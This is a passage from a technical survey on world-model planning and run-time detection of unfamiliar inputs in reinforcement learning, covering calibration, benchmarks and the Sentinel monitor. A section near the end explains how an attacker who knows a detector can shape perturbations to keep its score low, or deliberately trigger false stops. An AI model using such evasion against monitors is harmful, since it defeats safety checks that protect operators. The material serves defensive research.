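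The offline agents could also collect some of their own experience. Adding 10% at regular intervals generally restored performance, while adding 1% sometimes made training less stable. The adaptive version collected 2,000 steps whenever the model's loss on test episodes exceeded 1.35 times its loss on the buffer. It added 5.67% on average, ranging from 0% to 20% across tasks. These figures exclude the test episodes, which ran four at a time. In the maze, four episodes took 2,000 steps, as many as each addition to the buffer.

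### Penalising unfamiliar predictions

When no new data are available, the planner can avoid predictions that look unlike the old ones. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, trained an autoencoder on the latent states of DINO-WM's training images. For a plan with predicted states z₁, …, z_T and goal state z_g, CEM then minimises

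MSE(z_T, z_g) + w Σ MSE(yᵢ, zᵢ)

where yᵢ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of zᵢ and MSE is the mean squared difference. A larger weight w makes the planner more cautious.

They tested the method on simulated robots that push small particles, push a rope, or pick up and place a cloth. The training sets were deliberately small and came from random actions. The table shows the distance between the final arrangement and the goal, so lower is better:

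| Task | w = 0 (DINO-WM) | w = 0.125 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.375 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

The main results use the best weight for each task, which gives improvements of 7%, 27% and 42%. With a weight of 0.25 for every task, the improvement for rope is 18%. Each figure is an average over only five scenes, and the uneven results for cloth suggest a lot of noise. The method probably helps, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

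It also has a basic limitation, because a predicted state can be wrong even when it lies on the latent manifold. Tian and colleagues tested whether several novelty scores, including Jing and Boularias's, could distinguish plans that failed from plans that succeeded. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best score reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on the cube task. The final predicted states of almost all the failing plans lay as close to the training data as real images do. This makes sense because the planner searches for a prediction that resembles the goal, and the goal is a real observation.

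Tian and colleagues instead checked whether the predicted states matched the planned actions. They trained a small network to estimate, from two consecutive latent states, the sum of the five actions between them. If a plan's actions add up to 10 but the network estimates 5 from the predicted states, the plan receives a penalty. The network estimates only the sum because, in these tasks, different sequences with the same sum lead to nearly the same place.

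Without replanning, the check raised success from 39% to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on the cube task. With replanning, success on the cube task rose from 70% to 81%, but on Wall it barely changed, since the standard procedure there already stops each search after 10 rounds. The check didn't significantly help planners that rarely lost a solved problem, and in one block-pushing test success fell from 67% to 52%. It makes sense to first test whether longer searches do harm, by running the planner on about 50 problems in a simulator and carrying out its plan after every round.

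### Ensembles, short rollouts and new experience

An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same data from different initial weights. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere, so many offline algorithms subtract a multiple of this disagreement from the predicted reward. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a drawback of this penalty with two slot machines. The dataset covers only the first, which pays half the time. The models' predictions differ about ten times as much for the second, so an agent with a large penalty never tries it, even if it always pays.

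An ensemble also misses errors that all its members share. On Wall, Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement among five models, which raised success from 39% to 61%, while their own check reached 76%. The ensemble may have fallen short because all five models had learned from the faulty positions in the data.

Short rollouts limit compounding by starting from a recorded state and predicting only a few steps. The critic then has to estimate everything that follows. With predicted rewards r₀, r₁, … and a rollout of H steps, the critic's target is

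r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1} + γᴴQ

where Q is the critic's estimate at the last predicted state. With γ = 0.99, Q has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.08 after 256. Short rollouts therefore reduce the model's errors but leave the target exposed to the critic's.

Ni and colleagues removed the penalty and used long rollouts, ending each one when the models' disagreement exceeded a threshold based on the dataset. Rollouts routinely lasted 64 to 512 steps. Across 33 datasets, the algorithm performed about as well as the leading cautious ones and set new records on seven. With short rollouts, it severely overestimated values and failed. MAD-TD worked with one-step predictions, but its agent kept collecting real data that could correct its critic.

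Of these remedies, only collecting new experience shows what an unfamiliar action does, but it can be dangerous. *SAFER* (2026), a planner for self-driving cars, first learns from failures staged offline and labelled by an expert, then keeps updating its model on the states the planner reaches. If new experience can't be collected, an ensemble penalty is a reasonable choice when mistakes have serious consequences, and long rollouts with a disagreement limit are worth trying when the recorded behaviour is poor.

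Too much caution would also waste an advantage that planning has in unfamiliar settings. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, compared six methods on simple navigation tasks, and planning with a learned model worked best in new maze layouts. Planning still depended on the data, and its success in a two-room task fell from 79.6% to 34.4% when no recorded path went through the door. Success fell further for four of the other five methods, and the fifth still succeeded every time.

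### Following the model's gradient

A planner can use gradient descent on the predicted cost to adjust all the actions in a plan, instead of sampling thousands of sequences. This is much faster, but it relies on the model's gradients, which training on next-state prediction does little to control. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) measured the difference between the true and predicted costs in PointMaze, a navigation task. The difference grew steadily during gradient descent but stayed close to zero with CEM. Tian and colleagues also found that CEM lost no solved problems in PointMaze, but their results on Wall show that sampling is not always safe.

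Agrawal and colleagues tried two ways of retraining DINO-WM. The first ran the gradient planner, carried out its plans in a simulator and added the resulting states to the training data. The second made small changes to the recorded latent states and actions, chosen to increase the prediction error, and trained the model to predict the original next state anyway. These are the success rates in percent, with replanning:

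| Planner and model | Block pushing | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, original model | 76 | 68 | 80 |
| Gradient, trained on the planner's own states | 76 | 88 | 80 |
| Gradient, trained on adversarial changes | 92 | 98 | 96 |
| CEM, original model | 92 | 92 | 82 |

Gradient planning with the adversarially trained model took about a tenth of CEM's time. Training on the planner's own states helped in only one task, apparently because it did not make the predicted cost smoother. This fits the earlier argument that more points on a manifold need not determine the slopes perpendicular to it. It is less clear why new experience helped Chen and colleagues' agents so much more. One difference is that DreamerV3 trains a policy instead of optimising a new plan at each decision.

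Adversarial training can also make the model underestimate the effect of actions if it changes an action but keeps the target the same. This may be why large changes reduced performance.

*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) changes the planner instead. Its method, GRASP, adjusts the intermediate states as well as the actions, and penalises states that don't follow from one another under the model. It uses the model's gradients with respect to actions but not latent states, because latent-state gradients through large vision models are unreliable. On long tasks, GRASP outperformed both the cross-entropy method (CEM) and ordinary gradient descent.

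### Projecting diffusion plans back to the data

A diffusion planner generates a whole trajectory at once by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, so it does not predict each state from the previously predicted one. A second network estimates the trajectory's return, and its gradient shifts the trajectory towards higher return at each denoising step.

*Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (Lee and Choi, 2025) shows that the usual training of this second network gives the wrong gradient. The correct guide is the logarithm of the average of exp(return) over the clean trajectories that a noisy one could become, but the network learns the average return. If a noisy trajectory could become either of two equally likely clean ones, with returns of 0 and 4, the average return is 2 and the correct value is 3.3. For some noisy trajectories,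 the error in the gradient is at least proportional to the square root of the number of values in the plan, which means long plans can move far from the data.

The proposed remedy, LoMAP, needs no further training. After each guided step, it estimates the clean trajectory, finds the recorded trajectories most similar to it, and adds the current level of noise to them. It then applies principal component analysis to these noisy trajectories, keeps the directions that explain 99% of the variance, and projects the plan onto them.

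LoMAP reduced the number of plans that passed through walls and raised the average score on nine locomotion datasets from 77.5 to 82.8. The largest gains came in AntMaze, where a planner that first chooses intermediate goals improved from 55.3 to 86.7. Projection can still produce an infeasible plan. If the nearest recorded routes pass on both sides of a wall, the flat space fitted to them may include a route through the wall.

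Guidance towards safety can cause the same problem as guidance towards reward. *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* (2026) describes how strong guidance away from obstacles can produce a trajectory that avoids them but that the robot cannot follow. *VPFlow* (2026) searches over the random noise that a flow policy turns into actions, instead of pushing the actions directly, so the actions should remain similar to those in the data.

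### Moving along the latent manifold

Many planners measure progress by the straight-line distance between latent states, which can be misleading if the manifold is curved. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) examined this in Mountain Car, a task in which a car must build momentum to escape a valley. They trained a world model to predict the next image, collected its encoder's 64-dimensional latent states from 100 runs, and fitted a smooth curve through the average states for successive car positions.

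They then changed the latent state in small steps from one that represents a car at position −0.4 to one at 0.4. Along the curve, the decoded images showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. Along a straight line, the car became blurred or appeared in an ambiguous place, then jumped to its final position.

Distances along the curve correlated at 0.99 with distances between the corresponding position estimates, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. The decoded images are better evidence than the 0.99 correlation, because the researchers calculated the position estimates from the same latent states.

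The curve also nearly closes on itself, because the encoder produces similar latent states for a car at the left-hand wall and a car at the goal. The experiment did not include a planner, but one that minimised straight-line distance to the goal's latent state would treat a car at the wall as though it had almost reached the goal. Measuring distance along the curve would avoid this mistake, though Wurgaft and colleagues needed the car's true position in each image to fit the curve.

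## Detecting unfamiliar inputs while the agent runs

Better training and more cautious planning reduce the damage from unfamiliar inputs, but the agent will still encounter some. At every step, a run-time alarm computes a score that should rise when an input is unfamiliar, and triggers a response if the score passes a threshold.

### Six scores and their blind spots

All six scores below need only data from normal operation:

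| Score | Formula | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | ‖x − D(E(x))‖² | Wrong readings that lie on the learned surface |
| Mahalanobis distance | (x − μ)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(x − μ) | Gaps inside the cloud of data |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | average of ‖x − xⱼ‖ over the k nearest training inputs xⱼ | Small displacements where data are sparse |
| Ensemble disagreement | average of ‖fᵢ(x) − f̄(x)‖² over M networks | Errors that all the networks share |
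| Random-network error | ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ | Strange inputs on which f still matches g |
| Next-state error | smallest ‖s′ − ŝ′‖² over several predictions ŝ′ | Strange states whose next step is easy to predict |

E and D are an autoencoder's encoder and decoder. The training inputs have mean μ and covariance Σ, and the small constant λ keeps the matrix invertible. The networks fᵢ are the ensemble members, and f̄ is their average output. In the fifth row, g is a network with fixed random weights, and f learns to reproduce its output on the training data.

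The same fault can look normal on one score and abnormal on another. If the joint-angle data cover the whole circle evenly, their mean is (0, 0) and their covariance is half the identity matrix. Ignoring λ, the Mahalanobis score is then twice the squared distance from the origin, so every real reading scores 2, while a dead sensor that returns (0, 0) scores 0. The dead sensor's nearest-neighbour distance is 1, compared with almost 0 for a normal reading. But no score based on a single reading can detect a fault that moves the reading along the circle, just as projection can't correct one.

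Nearest-neighbour distance works less well in more dimensions, where even normal inputs are far apart. For camera images, detectors often measure distances between an encoder's features instead of between pixels. These detectors miss any unfamiliar image whose features are close to those of familiar images. Reconstruction error can also be computed for actions. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) adds noise to an action, removes it with a diffusion model trained on the dataset, and measures how far the result is from the original action.

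Ensemble disagreement and random-network error are closely related. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that, for infinitely wide networks with the same architecture, half the squared random-network error, averaged over K outputs, has the same distribution as the variance across K + 1 separately trained networks. One predictor can then replace an ensemble with much less computation, but using both scores adds little.

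Real networks can depart from this result. For example, ensemble members have different random weights on the robot's 80 silent contact sensors, so they disagree as soon as a force appears. Weight decay shrinks those weights in every member and removes the disagreement. It doesn't affect the fixed network g, which still responds to the force, so the random-network error should still rise.

The first five scores can detect an impossible posture from one observation. Detecting postures that are possible individually but not in that sequence requires a score that covers several steps. Next-state error always does, and the other scores can if their input is a window of recent readings. A cumulative sum helps detect slight but lasting changes. At each step, it adds the amount by which a score exceeds its normal average plus a margin, or subtracts the shortfall, and it resets to zero whenever the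 total would become negative.

A delayed sensor is particularly hard to detect. Once the delay has set in, the observations follow one another as they would without it. The only sign of the delay is that the observations no longer match the actions, and this mismatch is small if the torques change slowly.

### Setting the threshold

A detector usually gives lower scores to its training data than to new normal data, so the threshold should come from held-out episodes. A simple method is to choose a threshold that few normal steps exceed, but even a low false-alarm rate per step can produce false alarms in many episodes. If 0.1% of normal steps exceed the threshold and steps are independent, about 63% of normal 1,000-step episodes will raise at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Reducing that share to 5% would require a rate of about one step in 19,500.

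In practice, consecutive observations are similar, so high scores come in runs. If every run lasts 20 steps, a rate of 0.1% amounts to one run every 20,000 steps, and only about 5% of episodes contain one. The number of false alarms at a given per-step rate therefore depends on how long the runs last.

Conformal calibration avoids this problem by treating each episode as a single example, so the steps within an episode can depend on one another in any way. It records the highest score in each of M held-out episodes, sorts these scores from lowest to highest, and uses the one in position (1 − δ)(M + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. Here δ is the acceptable share of normal episodes with a false alarm. With 50 episodes and δ = 5%, the threshold is the second-highest score. If the new episode is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 51 is equally likely, its highest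 score exceeds the threshold with probability at most 2/51, or 3.9%.

This guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets one might have collected. About 28% of 50-episode sets give a threshold with an actual false alarm rate above 5%. With ten episodes, the lowest rate the method can guarantee is 1/11, or about 9%.

Exchangeability also fails when conditions change. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in the operator's behaviour among the reasons the guarantee may not hold after deployment. An updated policy also needs new calibration episodes.

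Calibrating a detector on normal episodes does not limit how many failures it misses. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) sets such a limit by calibrating on states in which a person would raise the alarm. Its system warns when the current state is close to one of these, and limits how often the robot reaches such a state without a warning. The method needs examples of these states, and a stricter limit can produce more false alarms.

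### Tests with known faults

In July 2026, Mittag and colleagues released OOD-RL-Bench, which compares detectors on faults whose starting time is known. Their agent lands a simulated spacecraft. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights and tested them on 20 flights for each of nine faults. Flights last up to 500 steps, and faults start at step 166.

Five faults alter the recorded observations, while the other four act during the flight. One of these four is a stuck actuator, which repeats an old action. The other three enlarge the spacecraft's movement per step, one suddenly, one gradually and one only when the main engine fires.

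The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty step scores higher than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Normal scores can drift during a flight, so Mittag and colleagues compared each faulty flight with a normal one at the same time steps. One detector, which measures how fast nearby trajectories separate, had an AUROC of 0.90 against earlier steps of the same flight but only 0.54 against matched steps of a normal flight, so it had mainly detected that the flight was in its later part.

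The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault. "Density" estimates how much training data lies near a state, "window" compares statistics of recent readings with normal ones, and "next state" is the next-state error described above. The fourth column gives the share of normal steps flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of faulty steps. The delay is measured using each detector's own threshold and can be at most 334 steps.

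| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Normal steps flagged | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Window | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Sensor dropout (readings set to zero) | Window | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Broken correlations (shuffled readings) | Window | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Sudden shift of all readings | Density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Delayed observations | Next state | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
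| Stuck actuator | Density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Larger movements | Next state | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Gradually larger movements | Next state | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Larger movements with main engine | Next state | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

Most of the sensor faults are easy to detect, and a window of readings can reveal broken correlations that no single sensor would. The density score did best on the stuck actuator because repeating the wrong action soon drives the spacecraft into unusual states, and the score detects those states rather than the fault itself.

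Next-state error had the highest average AUROC, 0.874, but took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score in the held-out data, which kept false alarms rare but delayed true ones. For the main-engine fault, the cumulative sum was fastest, at 146 steps, but its AUROC was 0.47, below the chance level of 0.5, so a short delay alone doesn't show that a method detects faults well.

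The benchmark used one policy in one environment. It also altered the observations after the flight, so the policy never reacted to the false readings as it would on a real spacecraft.

A broader follow-up, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, November 2026), compared fifteen detectors in six environments, with ten policies in each. Only four faults (noise, dropout, the sudden shift and the stuck actuator) met the study's criteria in every environment, so the main ranking omits the hardest faults.

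Mittag and colleagues' new detector compares how well one model predicts the next state with how well another predicts the previous one. It averaged 0.958, versus 0.917 for the next-state error from OOD-RL-Bench. But a control that used only the next-state model did about as well and raised alarms two steps sooner, so they recommend this simpler version. It scores each transition by how improbable it is under the model, compares that score with the normal value at that time step, and averages over the last 20 steps.

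Averaging raised the AUROC by 0.040 in a test at medium severity but delayed alarms by four steps. The older next-state score uses a single step, so averaging may explain much of the difference between it and the newer score. Comparing with the normal value at each time step raised the AUROC by only 0.009 but made alarms come 16 steps earlier. This comparison suits tasks that pass through the same phases at the same times, and would help less with a walker whose stride can be at any phase at a given step.

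In the follow-up, about 5% of normal steps exceeded the threshold for most detectors, or about 50 steps in a 1,000-step episode. The fastest detectors' reported delays of 11 to 13 steps would be longer with a threshold suitable for practical use.

Computing time also varied greatly. The new detector took 1.7 microseconds per step, while the older next-state error took 222 microseconds. Nasvytis and colleagues' detector, DEXTER, took about 18 milliseconds, more than twice the walker's 8-millisecond control step. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) matched or outperformed several earlier detectors with about 600 times less computing. It used only two statistics, an episode's mean and its similarity to a summary of the training data.

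### Sentinel: monitoring behaviour

Another approach is to monitor what the policy does. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, an alarm for robot policies that generate a short sequence of actions and carry out the first few before generating a new sequence. Sentinel uses separate monitors to detect erratic actions and steady behaviour that makes no progress.

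The first monitor, STAC, compares successive plans where they overlap. If a plan covers h steps and the robot executes k of them before replanning, the old and new plans share h − k steps. A robot passing an obstacle on the left should not suddenly plan to pass it on the right. Two sampled plans can differ by chance, so STAC draws many plans at each decision and measures the distance between the old and new distributions over the shared steps. It adds up these distances during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of totals from successful runs.

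STAC can't detect the failure when a robot steadily moves an object to the wrong place, so a vision-language model checks for such failures using the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is too slow to prevent a collision but acceptable when the robot is only stuck. Sentinel stops the robot if either monitor raises an alarm.

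The table gives the percentage of failures detected, followed by the percentage of successful runs without a false alarm:

| Test | STAC | Vision-language model | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box in simulation, erratic failures | 99 / 94 | 77 / 91 | 100 / 87 |
| Pushing a real chair | 80 / 90 | 90 / 100 | 100 / 90 |

In simulated tests with mostly steady failures, STAC alone detected 44% of failures and Sentinel detected 93%. Agia reports a detection rate above 97% across all the tests. The vision-language model needed video, because it classified every run as a failure when given only one image. The chair test had only ten failures, and a system with a true detection rate of 74% would catch all ten about one time in twenty.

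Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, found that running totals like STAC's detect failures late, mostly because failed runs last longer and so accumulate higher scores. On a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block, Agia reports a balanced accuracy above 90% for STAC, while Römer and colleagues measured 71%. The 71% is an average over several thresholds, which may account for part of the difference.

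### Unfamiliar inputs and actual failures

In the box-closing test, the policy succeeded in 41% of runs with unfamiliar boxes and failed in 9% of runs with familiar ones. Three detectors that measured distance in feature space raised an alarm in every run with an unfamiliar box, including the successful ones. Gleave and colleagues' humanoid runner also succeeded in unfamiliar conditions, almost always beating an unfamiliar opponent that moved at random.

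Römer and colleagues tried to separate the two cases by raising an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's actions are uncertain. They measure unfamiliarity by random-network error in the policy's feature space, and uncertainty by the entropy of many sampled actions. A clear choice between steering left and right has high variance but low entropy, so it doesn't count as uncertain.

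Tests on five robot tasks compared this rule with an alarm that needs only one of the two signs. The conformal threshold is set by the whole-episode method described above. The per-step threshold is a separate quantile for each time step and gives no guarantee for the episode as a whole.

| Signs required | Threshold | Failures detected | Successes without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Conformal | 59% | 87% |
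| Both | Per-step | 91% | 65% |
| Either | Conformal | 93% | 43% |

The paper's main results use the second row, where about a third of successful runs trigger false alarms. The conformal guarantee covers only familiar conditions, but these tests also include successes in unfamiliar ones. A detector that requires both signs also misses policies that are confidently wrong.

Disagreement among critics may be more relevant, because it shows whether an unfamiliar state makes the expected return uncertain. Danesh and colleagues used it to check a policy before deployment. They trained a policy for a four-legged robot in simulation, varying its body mass by up to 1 kg in either direction, then recorded ten runs of a safe default policy on the real robot. The critics disagreed too much on these recordings, so the new policy failed the check. After retraining with changes of up to 3 kg, the policy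 passed. It then completed every 60-second trial on three kinds of floor, including trials with a 3 kg load. They never ran the rejected policy on the real robot, so it is unclear whether it would have failed there.

### Attackers who know about the alarm

Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (*GeoDetect*, 2026) study attacks on models that link images and text. They argue that these attacks push an image's features off the manifold, and found that nearest-neighbour, Mahalanobis and density scores detect the attacks reliably. They report the same result for adaptive attacks, which take the detector into account. A policy may be harder to protect, since an attacker can choose when to attack and spread small changes over many steps.

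An attacker with access to the detector can search for the perturbation that does the most harm while keeping the detector's score low. Suppose the directions in which harm and the score rise fastest have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The attacker can remove the part of the perturbation that raises the score and rescale the rest to the original length. This leaves the score unchanged to first order and keeps √(1 − 0.25), or 87%, of the harm. In an image with thousands of pixels, avoiding one direction restricts the attacker little.

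An alarm based on reconstruction error is harder for an attacker to evade because the error rises in every direction normal to the learned surface. To keep the error low, the attacker has to move in tangent directions, where attacks on image classifiers needed much larger changes. The alarm can therefore make attacks more difficult but can't rule them out, since SHIFT's plausible false images had a lower reconstruction error than ordinary perturbations.

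Distance in feature space offers less protection if the attacker can alter an image so that its features match those of a different familiar scene. The policy then chooses an action for the wrong scene, and the detector raises no alarm. An attacker may also want to set off the alarm, because if the robot stops whenever an image looks strange, a sticker in front of the camera may be enough to halt it.

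### Responding to an alarm

A detector is useful only if the agent can do something safer than carry on. The main options have different costs and requirements:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Lost time, or a fall if the robot is moving | A safe way to stop from the current state |
| Switch to a simple controller | Slower or poorer work for a while | A controller that can cope with the current state without the suspect sensor |
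| Ask a person | Waiting time and the person's attention | A safe state to wait in and someone available |

Stopping works for a robot arm that can hold its position. A walking robot that cuts its torques mid-stride will probably fall, so it needs a controller that can bring it to a stable stand. That controller should not depend on the same faulty readings, and it needs testing from the states in which alarms occur, which it may never have handled.

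A person can often tell a harmless novelty from a real problem, and can demonstrate what the robot should do. But people respond slowly. The walker's full episode lasts 8 seconds, less than GPT-4o's average response time, so either kind of help would arrive too late to prevent a fall. The robot therefore usually has to stop or switch to the simple controller before asking for help.

False alarms can outnumber true ones even when the detector is good. Suppose 1% of episodes would end in failure, and the alarm catches 90% of these but also sounds in 5% of the others. In 10,000 episodes, there are 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of alarms are real. If stopping always prevents the failure, then stopping at every alarm is worthwhile when a failure is more than 6.5 times as bad as a stop. People who have to check every alarm may also start to ignore alarms.

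Two thresholds can reduce these drawbacks. The lower one could make the robot slow down or gather another observation, and the higher one could trigger the simple controller. Each threshold needs its own calibration on whole episodes. The alarm and the response also need to be tested together, by running normal and faulty episodes in a simulator with the alarm on and off and comparing returns and falls. OOD-RL-Bench can't currently support this test because its detectors score each flight only after it has ended.
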